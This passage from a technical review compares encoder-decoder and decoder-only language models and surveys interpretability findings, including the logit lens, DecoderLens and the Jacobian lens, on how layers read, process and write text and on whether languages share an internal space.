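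Comparisons at the last layer can also mislead. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (2026) found that in decoder-only models the vectors for a word's two senses separate and then move back together in the late layers, although the predictions still differ. Someone who checked only the final vectors might conclude that the model never distinguished the senses. Nobody seems to know yet whether encoder-decoder models show the same pattern.

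The two kinds of model also differ in which words in the context they use. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) traced how information reaches a pronoun when several earlier words indicate whom it refers to. Decoder-based models relied mostly on the last of those words, and encoder-based models on the first.

### How the field moved to one stack

Vaswani and colleagues designed the 2017 transformer for translation, where the input and output are separate texts. Google's T5 (2020) kept both the encoder and the decoder and treated every task as a conversion from one text to another, so that summarising an article and answering a question used the same model. OpenAI's GPT models used only a decoder. According to *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026), decoder-only models were less popular than the alternatives until the release of GPT-3 in 2020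 changed the direction of the field.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons for the change: a decoder-only model is simpler, uses all of its parameters to generate text, and can keep the same next-token objective from pretraining through fine-tuning. The guide adds that an encoder wastes capacity when the task is pure generation. That argument is weaker for conversions, which always have an input to process. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shift mostly to the success of the GPT models and point out that nobody had rigorously compared how the two designs scale.

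Suganthan, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Decoder-Based Language Models for Diverse Encoder Downstream Tasks* that encoder-only models still dominate classification and ranking.

Anyone can check the architecture of open models such as Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but developers of closed frontier models don't publish their models' architectures in full. The guide lists GPT-4 as decoder-only, which is plausible, but outsiders can't confirm it. Any statement about how the newest closed models process a prompt is also partly a guess.

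### Training both designs from scratch

To make the missing comparison, Zhang and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained decoder-only and encoder-decoder models in five sizes each, from about 150 million to about 8 billion parameters. They used roughly 1.6 trillion tokens of RedPajama V1, an open dataset. The largest decoder-only model had 32 layers, and the largest encoder-decoder model had 14 each in its encoder and decoder. Both designs used modern components, so the encoder-decoder models weren't held back by components from 2017.

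The objectives differed. The decoder-only models learned to predict every token in sequences of 2,048. For the encoder-decoder models, the researchers cut each sequence in half, gave the first 1,024 tokens to the encoder and trained the decoder to predict the other 1,024. They then tuned all the models to follow instructions on FLAN, a collection of more than 1,800 tasks, and tested them before and after on 13 tasks that included general knowledge, mathematics and translation. In zero-shot tests the model gets only the question, and in few-shot tests it also gets a handful of worked examples. The average scores at 8 billion parameters were:

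| Model | Zero-shot, before tuning | Few-shot, before tuning | Zero-shot, after tuning | Few-shot, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoder-decoder | 20.0 | 35.1 | 59.7 | 61.3 |
| Decoder-only | 31.1 | 43.4 | 58.3 | 59.0 |
| Decoder-only, tuned with bidirectional attention over the input | – | – | 63.0 | 62.5 |

Before tuning, the decoder-only models were clearly ahead. Increasing model size from 150 million to 8 billion parameters raised their zero-shot score by ten points and the encoder-decoder score by only two. They also predicted text better for a given number of parameters. When Zhang and colleagues compared models by training compute instead, the two types predicted text nearly equally well and improved at similar rates. The decoder-only models still did best for most compute budgets, especially the larger ones.

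Instruction tuning removed most of the gap. Across the five sizes and two kinds of test, the encoder-decoder model scored higher in seven of the ten comparisons. The order changed from one size to the next (at 2 billion parameters the decoder-only model scored higher on both), so a difference of a point or two probably doesn't mean much.

The encoder-decoder models also needed about half the computation of decoder-only models of the same size, because each token goes through only one of their two stacks. On the same hardware, they processed more examples per second in both training and inference, and this advantage grew with model size.

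The last row of the table is the most relevant to whether lacking an encoder hurts a decoder-only model. There, the researchers kept the single stack but removed the causal mask between input tokens during tuning, which turns the model into a prefix language model. This raised the decoder-only score in nine of the ten comparisons and put it above the encoder-decoder score in nine of the ten. On these tasks, much of an encoder's contribution to quality seems to come from attention in both directions, which a single stack can also provide, and the second stack mainly saves computation.

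The results before tuning have a serious confound. All the models trained on the same text, but the encoder-decoder models predicted only half of it, about 0.8 trillion tokens instead of 1.6 trillion. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the decoder-only models lead mostly because the causal objective matches the tests more closely. They also suggest that their zero-shot prompts may not have suited the encoder-decoder models.

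Whether to correct for the missing tokens is debatable, however. An encoder that reads in both directions can't learn by predicting its next input token, because that token is already visible to it. A causal stack can learn from a prediction at every position, so learning more from the same text is arguably a real advantage of the design. A decoder-only model trained only on the second half of each sequence would help separate the effect of the architecture from that of the objective.

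On long texts, the decoder-only models predicted about equally well up to 4,096 tokens, twice their training length, and then deteriorated sharply. The encoder-decoder models deteriorated more gradually, but they often predicted less well below 4,096 tokens. Their cross-attention stayed on largely the same subset of input tokens throughout the output. The attention was averaged over all heads and layers, so the averages could hide heads that move through the input, as one would expect in translation.

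### Turning one design into the other

If a decoder-only model already computes most of what an encoder would at the prompt positions, its weights should be a good starting point for an encoder. Zhang, Moiseev and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* with Gemma 2, a family of open decoder-only models from Google. They copied the weights into both an encoder and a decoder, removed the causal mask from the encoder, and initialised the cross-attention from the self-attention weights. The converted models matched the originals after tens of billions of tokens of further training, compared with 8 trillion tokens in the pretraining dataset.

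The converted 2B model, with 2 billion parameters in each stack, eventually scored 49.7 on the pretraining benchmarks, against 47.9 for the original. The comparison favors the encoder-decoder design, which has twice the parameters, though it takes a similar amount of compute to run. Extra training doesn't explain the whole gain, because training the original on another 6 trillion tokens raised its score only to about 48.6.

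Zhang and colleagues also tested a version whose encoder kept the causal mask. It scored 4.1 points lower than the bidirectional version after pretraining and 4.7 points lower after instruction tuning. It still beat the original Gemma 2 by 2.7 points after instruction tuning, so removing the causal mask doesn't explain all of the bidirectional version's improvement over Gemma 2.

In another test relevant to the prompt state, they attached a small classifier to the vector at the last input token and fine-tuned each model on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. When fine-tuning started from the pretrained 2B models, the decoder-only version scored 75.5 and the encoder-decoder version 88.1. When it started from versions that had already been through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, the scores were 86.2 and 87.9. These results may mean that post-training teaches a decoder-only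 model to gather the information it needs at the end of the prompt, where the response begins. But the experiment wasn't designed to test this, and the earlier training might have helped with the tasks themselves.

Converting the models to encoder-decoders showed no clear benefit for translation, the task the encoder-decoder transformer was invented for. After reinforcement learning, the converted 2B model scored 59.9 on a translation benchmark, and the original scored 65.2. The converted and original 9B models scored almost the same, at 71.1 and 72.0. The converted models did better on program-writing tests at both sizes.

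A newer release brings the designs closer together. Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues (2025), in *T5Gemma 2*, converted the later Gemma 3 models and merged the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into one operation. The keys and values come from the output tokens and the encoder's final vectors, joined into one list:

$$K=[X;H]\,W_K,\qquad V=[X;H]\,W_V.$$

Merging the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention lets a single softmax divide attention between the English sentence and the German words so far, much as in a decoder-only model. In a test on a 2B model, this lowered the average score by about 0.3 points and saved 6.5% of the parameters. Keeping separate cross-attention in only one of every six decoder layers lowered the score by 1.3 points, so the decoder apparently benefits from attending to the input at many depths.

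The released models range from 270 million to 4 billion parameters per stack. At the largest size, T5Gemma 2 scores slightly lower than Gemma 3 on reasoning and factual questions before tuning (60.8 against 62.4) and much higher on long inputs (57.1 against 50.7). It does so even though its training sequences were no longer than about 16,000 tokens and the tests went up to 128,000. All three papers come from Google and have Biao Zhang as lead author, so independent replications would be useful.

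### What an encoder's layers contain

The logit lens doesn't work on an encoder, because an encoder's vectors never go through the unembedding matrix. Langedijk, Mohebbi and colleagues (2023), in *DecoderLens*, found a way round this by using the whole decoder as the lens. They stop the encoder at layer $i$ and let the decoder write an output from the unfinished vectors:

$$\mathrm{DecoderLens}(w,i)=\mathrm{Dec}\big(f(\mathrm{Enc}(w)_i)\big),$$

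where $f$ is the normalisation that usually comes between the stacks. The result is a full text for each encoder layer instead of a single token.

They applied it to NLLB, a translation model, with a sentence about a man who appeared on a "shopping television channel". From the first encoder layer, the decoder produced fluent French that shared only the topic of television with the source. In the translation from the fourth layer, the television channel had been put up for sale. The translation from the fifth layer included the man and dropped the sale, and the one from the eleventh had the right date, "late 2017". For languages with little training data, all the intermediate layers yielded poor translations.

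The evidence was clearer in a small model trained to find values for the variables that make a logical formula true. The third of its six encoder layers was enough for formulas that can be solved by considering each variable separately. When two variables depended on each other, the third layer usually led to an answer that treated them separately, and later layers corrected it.

The fluency of these outputs can also be misleading. When Langedijk and colleagues fed the logic decoder random noise, it still wrote variables and values in the right order. A well-formed sentence from an early layer may therefore come mostly from the decoder rather than the layer, and nonsense may mean only that the decoder can't interpret that layer's vectors.

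Later work on Whisper, OpenAI's encoder-decoder model for transcribing speech, weakens the idea that the encoder only reads and the decoder only writes. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) made 700 recordings in which one word was unexpected, such as "white lice" instead of "white rice". Whisper wrote the expected word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activations of individual components with those from a recording of white noise. This restored the spoken word in 130 cases when done in the encoder and 126 when done in the decoder. An encoder that processed only sound shouldn't prefer "rice" to "lice". But 120 of the errors could be fixed by intervening in either stack, so the experiment doesn't show that the preference is in one place.

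The encoder's representations also depend on what the decoder has to produce. In *Languages in Whisper-Style Speech Encoders Align Both Phonetically and Semantically*, Shim, De Cristofaro and colleagues (2025) used encoder vectors to match spoken sentences with their translations, after removing names and loanwords that sound alike in both languages. Matching accuracy was still far above chance in Whisper's final encoder layers. In a related pair of models, matching was more accurate in the one trained on translation as well as transcription. For Javanese, which Whisper doesn't officially support, stopping the encoder three layers early reduced the character error rate from 41.3% to 36.1%. Using the full encoder had put more Indonesian words in the transcript.

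### In what sense the prompt is encoded

The prompt positions of a decoder-only model do much of what an encoder does. The model processes the whole input in parallel at these positions before it generates any output. Later text doesn't change the resulting vectors, and the model uses them through attention as it generates the response. The quick conversion of Gemma 2 suggests that the weights needed for encoding are already there, or nearly so. Some decoder-only systems also contain a separate encoder for other media. Qwen2-Audio, which Glazer and colleagues also studied, puts the output of Whisper's encoder before the text tokens.

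The prompt positions only partly resemble an encoder. A prompt position can't use the words that follow it, so the content of a request may be spread over several positions or gathered late, and an experimenter who looks for the meaning of "bank" at "bank" may not find it there. Prompt positions are also trained to predict the next word. If "of" follows "bank" in the pretraining text, the last layer at "bank" has to predict "of", while an encoder's last layer only has to be useful to the decoder. The top layers at a prompt position may therefore contain a prediction of the user's next word rather than the best representation of the text so far.

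Having an encoder wouldn't settle which of the three accounts is right, either. An encoder-decoder model also generates one token at a time and attends to the input at every step. Its encoder may represent meaning in a neutral form, in a form close to English, or in a form suited to the target language.

A decoder-only model also keeps encoding text as it generates, because its own output becomes part of the input for the next token. When it has written three lines of a Python function, the keys and values for those lines are in the same cache as those for the request, and the same attention heads attend to both. The fourth line depends on the variable names in the first three as much as on the user's description.

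## What happens across the layers between reading and writing

A decoder-only model has no separate encoder, but it might still read in its early layers, compute in its middle layers and write in its late ones, as Wu and colleagues assume in their semantic hub hypothesis. Two studies have examined the layers directly, and Wes Gurnee is an author of both. They support a rough version of this order but differ on where writing begins, and the evidence is weakest for the early layers.

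### Dropping and swapping layers

Running a model without one of its layers is a simple test that can show how much that layer matters. Lad and colleagues did this with eight GPT-2 and Pythia models, part of a larger set of 16 open models with 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. When layer $\ell$ is dropped, it adds nothing to the residual stream, so $h_\ell$ passes on unchanged. They also swapped neighbouring layers by running layer $\ell+1$ before layer $\ell$.

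With one layer dropped or two layers swapped, and no retraining, the models kept 72–95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Changes to the first and last few layers caused most of the damage. Dropping or swapping the first layer made every model spread its probability over a very large number of tokens. Swapping the last two layers did the same to some models, but the GPT-2 models mostly kept their predictions. In the middle layers, swapping two did less harm than dropping one.

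Neighbouring middle layers seem to do overlapping work, and their order often matters little. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each layer needs the finished output of the one before. Format conversions may be less robust, though. The researchers used a general sample of text, where nearby words often determine the next one, and none of their three benchmarks involved a change of format.

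### Four proposed stages

Lad and colleagues combine these results with other measurements to propose four stages. The first is detokenization, in which the early layers assemble tokens into words and names. Attention in these layers goes mostly to nearby tokens and becomes less local with depth. In Pythia 2.8B, for example, one early head moves information from the first pieces of a long word such as "refurbishments" to its last piece.

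In the next stage, feature engineering, the vectors gain information about meaning but do not yet indicate a particular next token. Lad and colleagues trained a probe at each layer to tell whether a word has the same sense in two phrases, such as "the river bank" and "the robbed bank". The probes' accuracy rose through the early layers, peaked near the middle and then fell. Around that peak, the logit lens still spread probability over many tokens.

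From about the middle layer, the logit lens's probabilities concentrate on fewer tokens and approach the model's final probabilities. Lad and colleagues call this prediction ensembling because many neurons seem to contribute together. They found that prediction neurons, which strongly raise the scores of a few tokens, start to appear around the middle layer and are most common about 85% of the way through the model. A probe that combined several of these neurons predicted whether the next token would end in "-ing" better than a probe on any single one.

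In the final layers, suppression neurons, which lower the scores of a few tokens, outnumber prediction neurons. Running a block of later layers twice made the final prediction more confident. Lad and colleagues first named this stage residual sharpening, then renamed it residual calibration in the version published in 2025, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*.

All of this describes averages. Lad and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries are approximate, that several stages can occur in one layer, and that individual tokens may follow different paths. The early probabilities may be spread out because the model has not yet narrowed down the next token, or just because its vectors are not in the output's coordinates.

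### How the Jacobian lens works

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic developed the Jacobian lens to correct for those changing coordinates. They introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and applied it mainly to Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each layer $\ell$ they compute one matrix:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

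Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual-stream vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the last-layer vector at the same position or a later one. The expression in brackets is a Jacobian, a square table showing how much each number in the final vector changes when one number in the earlier vector changes slightly. The $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average over positions and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. To read a vector, the researchers multiply it by this average and then apply the model's usual output step:

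$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Otherwise the top tokens are the ones the vector would make more likely, now or later, in a typical context.

The averaging matters because a Jacobian from a single prompt mixes a direction's general effect with its particular use in that prompt. Suppose that, in three contexts, nudging the model along one direction changes the score for "rugby" by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, and nudging it along another changes the score by 3, −3 and 0. The first averages 1 and the second averages 0, even though the second has a larger effect in two of the three contexts. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) derives the general result that averaging favours directions whose effects are large and consistent across contexts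 and positions. It also proves that such a direction can account for an arbitrarily large or small share of the variation in the model's vectors, so the lens isn't a guide to what most of a vector contains.

Averaging over every pair of positions may be wasteful. According to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (2026), the Jacobians are large mainly for positions close together and for a few positions with widespread effects. The paper proposes leaving out the remaining pairs, which it treats as noise.

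The tuned lens also uses a learned linear map for each layer, but Gurnee and colleagues found that when a prompt required an unstated intermediate step, it tended to show the answer instead of that step. Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, offers an explanation in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, which he wrote at Anthropic's request. In his account, a map fitted to later vectors picks up whatever later layers usually compute from a concept, whereas a Jacobian measures the effect of a change too small to trigger that computation.

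### Three bands of layers

Gurnee and colleagues number layers by their depth as a percentage, from 0 to 100. Up to about layer 38, the readouts are mostly noise. From there to about layer 92, they are often words for concepts that are neither in the input nor about to appear in the output. In the last few layers, they mostly match the next token.

In one test, Sonnet 4.5 was instructed to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". At the token "ook", inside "crookedly", the middle-layer readouts included "fruit", "thinking" and "orange". The final-layer readouts switched to "edly", the next token to copy.

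The middle band can also contain several steps in order. For the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", Opus 4.5 answers 49. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the readout at around layer 71, 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers.

The boundaries fall in similar places when measured over many prompts. Around layer 38, the readouts begin to concentrate on a few tokens, and the same concept begins to persist across neighbouring positions. Near the final layer, this persistence fades and the top readout becomes much better at predicting the next token.

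These measures all depend on the lens, so the early band could appear empty because the lens fails there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore ran a check that doesn't use the lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they filled the gap with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and varied the proportions. In the early layers, the resulting vector moved smoothly from one country to the other as the proportions changed. From about layer 38, it stayed close to one country, then switched abruptly to the other. Something seems to change at that depth, at least for ambiguous country names, but the test provides little evidence about what else the early layers compute.

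Interventions give better evidence of the order in which a model works. To complete the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model must identify a spider before it can answer 8. Swapping the lens directions for "spider" and "ant" changed the answer to 6. On 50 two-step prompts, swaps like this produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier in the layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the model identifies the animal before it works out the number of legs.

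Lad and colleagues place the start of writing at around the midpoint of the layers, while Gurnee and colleagues place it above layer 90. The difference may come partly from definitions. Lad and colleagues count a neuron as predictive if it raises the scores of particular tokens, and every direction the Jacobian lens finds has that effect on average. The same layers could therefore count as "writing" in one study and as "concepts" in the other. The models also differ in size and training, so there may be no single boundary.

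### What fails without the middle-band content

To test whether the model needs these concepts, Gurnee and colleagues found the ten most active lens directions at each position and removed the vector's component along each one. They excluded directions for the model's ten most likely output tokens to avoid deleting the answer directly. They repeated this over narrower and wider ranges of layers and tested the model on 14 tasks.

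Even the strongest version barely affected multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification, grammaticality judgements or finding an answer in a passage. Performance on translation, sonnet writing, decoding a Caesar cipher, summarising, analogies, trivia and two-step questions fell well below that of an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. Translation and cipher decoding both turn one format into another, so these results are some of the most direct evidence that the middle band matters for conversion.

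Output length may explain part of the pattern. Most of the tasks that survived ask the model to choose or copy something, while a translation needs many correct tokens in a row, so errors have more chances to build up. Because the method spared only likely outputs, it may also have deleted words the model would need a few tokens later. But the answers to trivia and two-step questions are short, so length can't explain the whole pattern.

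On school mathematics problems, the damage reduced accuracy much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. Gurnee and colleagues interpret this to mean that the text holds intermediate results that the model would otherwise have to keep in the middle band.

A model can use a format correctly while misnaming it. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 eight passages and swapped the lens direction for each passage's language with another, for example Spanish with French. When asked to name the language, the model answered "French", and when asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. "Spanish" appeared in the readouts about equally often whether or not the task depended on it.

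But the swap covered only the question, so the Spanish passage was still intact in the cache and the model may have continued from that. A test with line lengths avoids this problem. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a text with regular line breaks, no character counts appeared in the readouts. The researchers swapped any count in the forties for one in the sixties at every position, and the breaks didn't move. When they asked for the length of a line, counts appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. A model can evidently follow some features of a format without using the concepts that this lens can read.

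Different parts of the middle band may also do different jobs. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, describe a test they prompted. The model read a passage that implied France without naming it, then had to name the country or deliberately name a different one. Removing the "France" direction from the later part of the band made "France" less likely under both instructions. Removing it from the earlier part barely affected naming, but the model failed to avoid "France" about five times as often. The earlier part of the band may therefore hold concepts that the model uses but is not about to write.

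In a related preliminary test, the first word of each sequence determined the last, as with "violin" and "river". Suppressing the lens directions impaired completion when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent. If this result holds up, the middle band may matter most when a response depends on something much earlier in the text.

### Limits and independent tests

Like the logit lens, the Jacobian lens is limited to single vocabulary tokens. In the same collection of commentaries, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues say it might miss the concept "sheepdog" and the difference between a dog that does something and a dog that something happens to. Missing that difference would be a serious problem for studying conversions, because "the dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" use the same words but need different translations. The limit to single tokens also makes it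 hard to count the concepts in the middle band. Gurnee and colleagues found about 25 active lens directions at a time, but several can belong to one idea.

The lens directions also account for less than 10% of the variation in the model's vectors, but their influence seems disproportionately large. In one test, Gurnee and colleagues built vectors for unstated intermediate concepts without using the lens, then split each one into the part that lens directions could express and the rest. The lens part held roughly 10–15% of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer as intended on 61% of 90 prompts, while swapping the rest did so on 28%. When they also held the relevant lens directions fixed, swapping the rest worked on 6%. So, at least for two-step factual questions, most of the effect goes through the part that lens directions can express.

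Butlin and colleagues aren't yet convinced that these directions form a single system. The lens selects directions that strongly affect later text, so they could all be influential even if the model uses them in unrelated ways. Some attention heads copy lens directions between positions unusually well, but Butlin and colleagues find this inconclusive because the scores are averages and the heads might copy only some of the directions. Even so, loosely related concepts could be enough for conversion, because the shared-meaning account requires later layers to be able to use the content, whether or not it all passes through one mechanism.

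Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia repeated parts of the work using the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They averaged over only 25 prompts because Anthropic's comparisons had shown that ten work almost as well as a thousand. Qwen's layers fell into four or five overlapping bands, less clearly separated than the three in Claude. The results for multilingual prompts and misspelled words replicated, but those for poetry and arithmetic did not. On two-step facts, swapping the answer worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, perhaps because pairs such as France and Paris are too closely related. Nanda suggests that experimental error or Qwen's weaker abilities could explain the failures. He still finds the central claim persuasive, though not every detail about the bands.

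Qwen has single tokens for some Chinese phrases, including one that means "what does it mean", and the same group found that the lens showed these tokens on puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous text. The lens might not show the same kind of processing in an English-centred model, because no single token describes it.

*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a less favourable result. The logit lens recovered the model's own next token better than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 medium. It also did better on tokens up to five positions ahead, where the Jacobian lens should have an advantage. This is weak evidence against the findings in Claude, because the models are small, the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2, and none of the tests looked for intermediate concepts. The experimenter is also a self-described beginner who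 fitted the Jacobian lens on 30 to 150 sequences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the bands exist in every transformer. This is now easier to check, because Lin and Chanin (2026) announced ready-made lenses for 12 models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen, in *Welcome to the J-Space*.

### Layers are not the same as time

Every token of the prompt and the response goes through every layer, so the layers are not split into early ones that read the prompt and late ones that write the response. During prefill, the late layers predict the next token at every prompt position, although only the last prediction contributes a token to the response. At each decoding step, the early layers process the model's previous token and the late layers select the next one.

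In the arithmetic example, Opus 4.5 has to work out 21, 42 and 49 in one pass when it answers directly, and a longer calculation might run out of layers. If it writes "21" first, that result is available from the first layer at the next position. This fits the finding that written reasoning protects performance on mathematics problems from suppression. A model that writes code can get the same benefit by storing an intermediate result in a named variable.

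Content from prefill can also stay unused for many tokens. When Gurnee and colleagues added the "lightning" direction throughout a user's message that asked the model to report any inserted thought, the model wrote "lightning" only at the point in its response where it reported what it had detected. Disabling the top 1% of heads that copy lens directions between positions cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%, while disabling random heads didn't lower it.

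The Jacobian lens averages over both kinds of movement, through the layers and across positions, so it doesn't separate reading the prompt from writing the response. Shao, Zhang and colleagues, in *DecodeShare*, a paper from the 2026 ICML conference, test that difference more directly. They look for a small set of directions that many tasks share in the model's vectors during decoding. They then remove those directions only while the model generates its response, which leaves the cached prompt untouched. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the shared directions, removing them means

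$$h'=h-UU^{\top}h.$$

Interfering with directions found during generation damaged the model's decisions far more than interfering to the same extent with random directions or with directions found during prefill. The same layers therefore seem to rely on partly different directions when processing a prompt and when generating a response. An experimenter who studies only prompt processing could miss directions that matter during generation.

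However, directions that many tasks share are unlikely to hold the content of any one request. Removing them may disrupt something general, such as how the model produces an answer, rather than the conversion from English to Python. Shao and colleagues also found that the shared directions overlap with common steering vectors. Removing this overlap made steering less sensitive to the prompt's template but reduced performance on some tasks. This makes the steering tests that compare the three accounts harder to interpret, because a vector meant to change the topic or the language may also disturb something that every response needs.

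## Whether different languages and formats share one internal space

The shared-meaning account predicts that texts with the same meaning have similar vectors in the middle layers, and that a vector change that alters meaning in one format has the same effect in another. Testing the first prediction can only show a correlation, while testing the second requires an intervention on the model. Wu and colleagues tested both as part of their work on the semantic hub hypothesis, using languages, arithmetic, formal semantics, images and sound.

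### Comparing translations

Wu and colleagues measure the similarity of two vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a,b)=\frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors. In an invented model, each vector has three numbers. The first is large for every text, the second depends on the content, and the third depends on the language. An English sentence about a frozen river has the vector (5, 2, 0), its Chinese translation has (5, 1, 1), and a Chinese sentence about taxes has (5, −1, 1). The English sentence has a similarity of 0.96 with its translation and 0.82 with the sentence about taxes.

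The two unrelated sentences score as high as 0.82 almost entirely because of the first number, which every text shares. Wu and colleagues therefore subtract the average score of unrelated pairs at each layer, which leaves 0.14 in this example. Both candidates are in Chinese, so the language component doesn't affect which one scores higher.

The test used 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences from a professionally translated collection, and four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: Llama-2 and Llama-3 (trained mostly on English), Baichuan-2 (mostly on Chinese) and BLOOM (on a fairly balanced mixture). Wu and colleagues took the vector at the last token, where a causal model has access to the whole sentence. They added "This represents", or its Chinese equivalent, after each sentence because the English-dominated models tended to switch back to English once a Chinese sentence was complete.

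In all four models, translations were more similar than unrelated sentences, and the difference was largest in the middle layers. BLOOM showed the effect too, so it doesn't seem to require a dominant language.

However, a vector that encoded only the topic, or only a list of the words used, would also pass this test. Converting a text requires more information, such as who did what to whom, since "Eleanor sold Evelyn the cake" and "Evelyn sold Eleanor the cake" contain the same words but describe different sales.

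### Sentence structure, arithmetic, images and sound

The formal semantics experiment addresses this weakness. Wu and colleagues used COGS, a dataset of artificial English sentences, each paired with a formula that specifies who did what. For the first cake sentence, the formula contains a selling event with Eleanor as the agent, Evelyn as the recipient and the cake as the theme (the thing sold). For 2,233 sentences with two names, they swapped the names in the formula, which made it wrong without changing its words. The sentence's vector was closer to the correct formula's vector than to the swapped formula's, even after they shuffled the order of the formula's parts. This is the strongest of the similarity results, because a vector that recorded only which words appear couldn't distinguish the two formulas. BLOOM, however, did little better than chance.

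A related test with the logit lens gave less consistent results. When Llama-3 was about to write a name, the word "agent" almost always scored higher than "recipient" or "theme", regardless of which role was correct. The correct role scored highest only after the researchers subtracted each word's average score, and Llama-2 didn't show this pattern.

An arithmetic experiment compared expressions in numerals with expressions in English words. The representation of "5+3" was very similar to that of "five plus three", which is unsurprising because the embeddings of "5" and "five" are already close. It was also more similar to that of "two plus six", which has the same value, than to those of expressions with other values. This could mean the model represents the result. But sums with the same value also tend to contain numbers of similar size, so a rough encoding of their size might explain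 some of the effect.

The logit lens gave a weaker result for numbers than for Chinese. When Llama-3 processed Chinese text from Wikipedia, the English translation of the next word was more probable than the Chinese word itself from about layer 17 to layer 31. When it was about to write a number, the numeral and the English number word were about equally probable until layer 25, after which the numeral became more probable.

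Images and sound gave similar results. In LLaVA and Chameleon, two models that process pictures as well as text, an image was closer to its own caption than to other captions. In SALMONN, which processes audio, the same was true of sound clips and labels such as "duck quacking". When LLaVA processed plain red, green, blue or black images, the closest token in its vocabulary was the right colour word for up to about a fifth of the image patches in some middle layers. However, a finer test that matched patches with the objects in them gave clear results only in LLaVA. Developers also commonly build such systems on an existing text model, so training may only have to connect images to that model's existing space. This is easier than developing a space shared by two languages from the start.

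### Steering one format with another

Wu and colleagues then used English to change what the models did in other formats. For sentiment, they took the difference between a model's middle-layer vectors for "Good" and "Bad" and added it while the model continued Spanish or Chinese texts. They used middle-layer vectors instead of output directions because the output directions for "Good" and "Bad" might align with those for *Bueno* and *Malo*, and an effect caused by that alignment would show little about the middle layers.

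In Llama-3, English trigger words worked about as well as words in the language of the text, with little loss of fluency. Wu and colleagues report very similar trends for Llama-2, but the Llama-2 results include at least one clear exception. When they pushed Spanish text towards negative sentiment, English words lowered the average score from 0.144 to 0.097, while Spanish words lowered it only to 0.143.

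The arithmetic edits worked more reliably. Given an expression such as "4=1+", the model would normally write 3. The researchers took a direction for changing "three" to "two" from English sentences such as "Eight equals to five plus" and added it at the plus sign. They counted an edit as successful only if the model wrote 2 followed by "+1", giving the correct equation "4=1+2+1". At the best edit strength, this happened in over 90% of 846 cases.

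Wu and colleagues take the extra "+1" as a sign that the edit affected the model's reasoning as well as its next token. The token-by-token account explains it more simply. Once the text contains "4=1+2", the equation is wrong as it stands, and any model that can do the sum is likely to add "+1". The more informative finding is that a direction obtained from English words reliably changed a numeral.

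The image experiment better checks whether the intervention simply forces a word into the output. The researchers showed Chameleon pictures with two colours, replaced the vectors for one colour with the direction for a third, and asked which two colours were present. If the new direction had only made the model more likely to write the new colour's name, the model should also have become worse at naming the untouched colour. At the best layer, the model named both the new colour and the untouched one in more than 80% of 48 combinations. In SALMONN, adding the direction for a different animal to a sound clip shifted the answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" as expected.

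### Swapping parts of a request

A model with a shared space might still mix the content, the target format and the operation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tested whether they could change each separately in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They asked it in English, French and Chinese to complete the same short sentence giving the opposite of "small".

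To find what to change, the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a more readable substitute for the model's feed-forward networks. It describes the networks' activity with 30 million features. Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to recognisable concepts. The researchers used the transcoder to find which features seemed to lead to the answer, then changed those features in the original model.

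The three requests activated similar features. Some represented smallness, others the search for an opposite, and a separate set tracked the language through cues such as an opening quotation mark in French text. Lindsey and colleagues then made three swaps:

- **The operation.** They replaced the "opposite" features at the last position with "synonym" features from an English prompt. In each language, the model then gave a synonym of "small".
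- **The content.** They replaced the features for smallness on the word itself with features for heat, again from English. The model gave the opposite of "hot" in the language of the request.
- **The language.** They replaced the early features that detect one language with those for another. The model gave the same answer in the new language.

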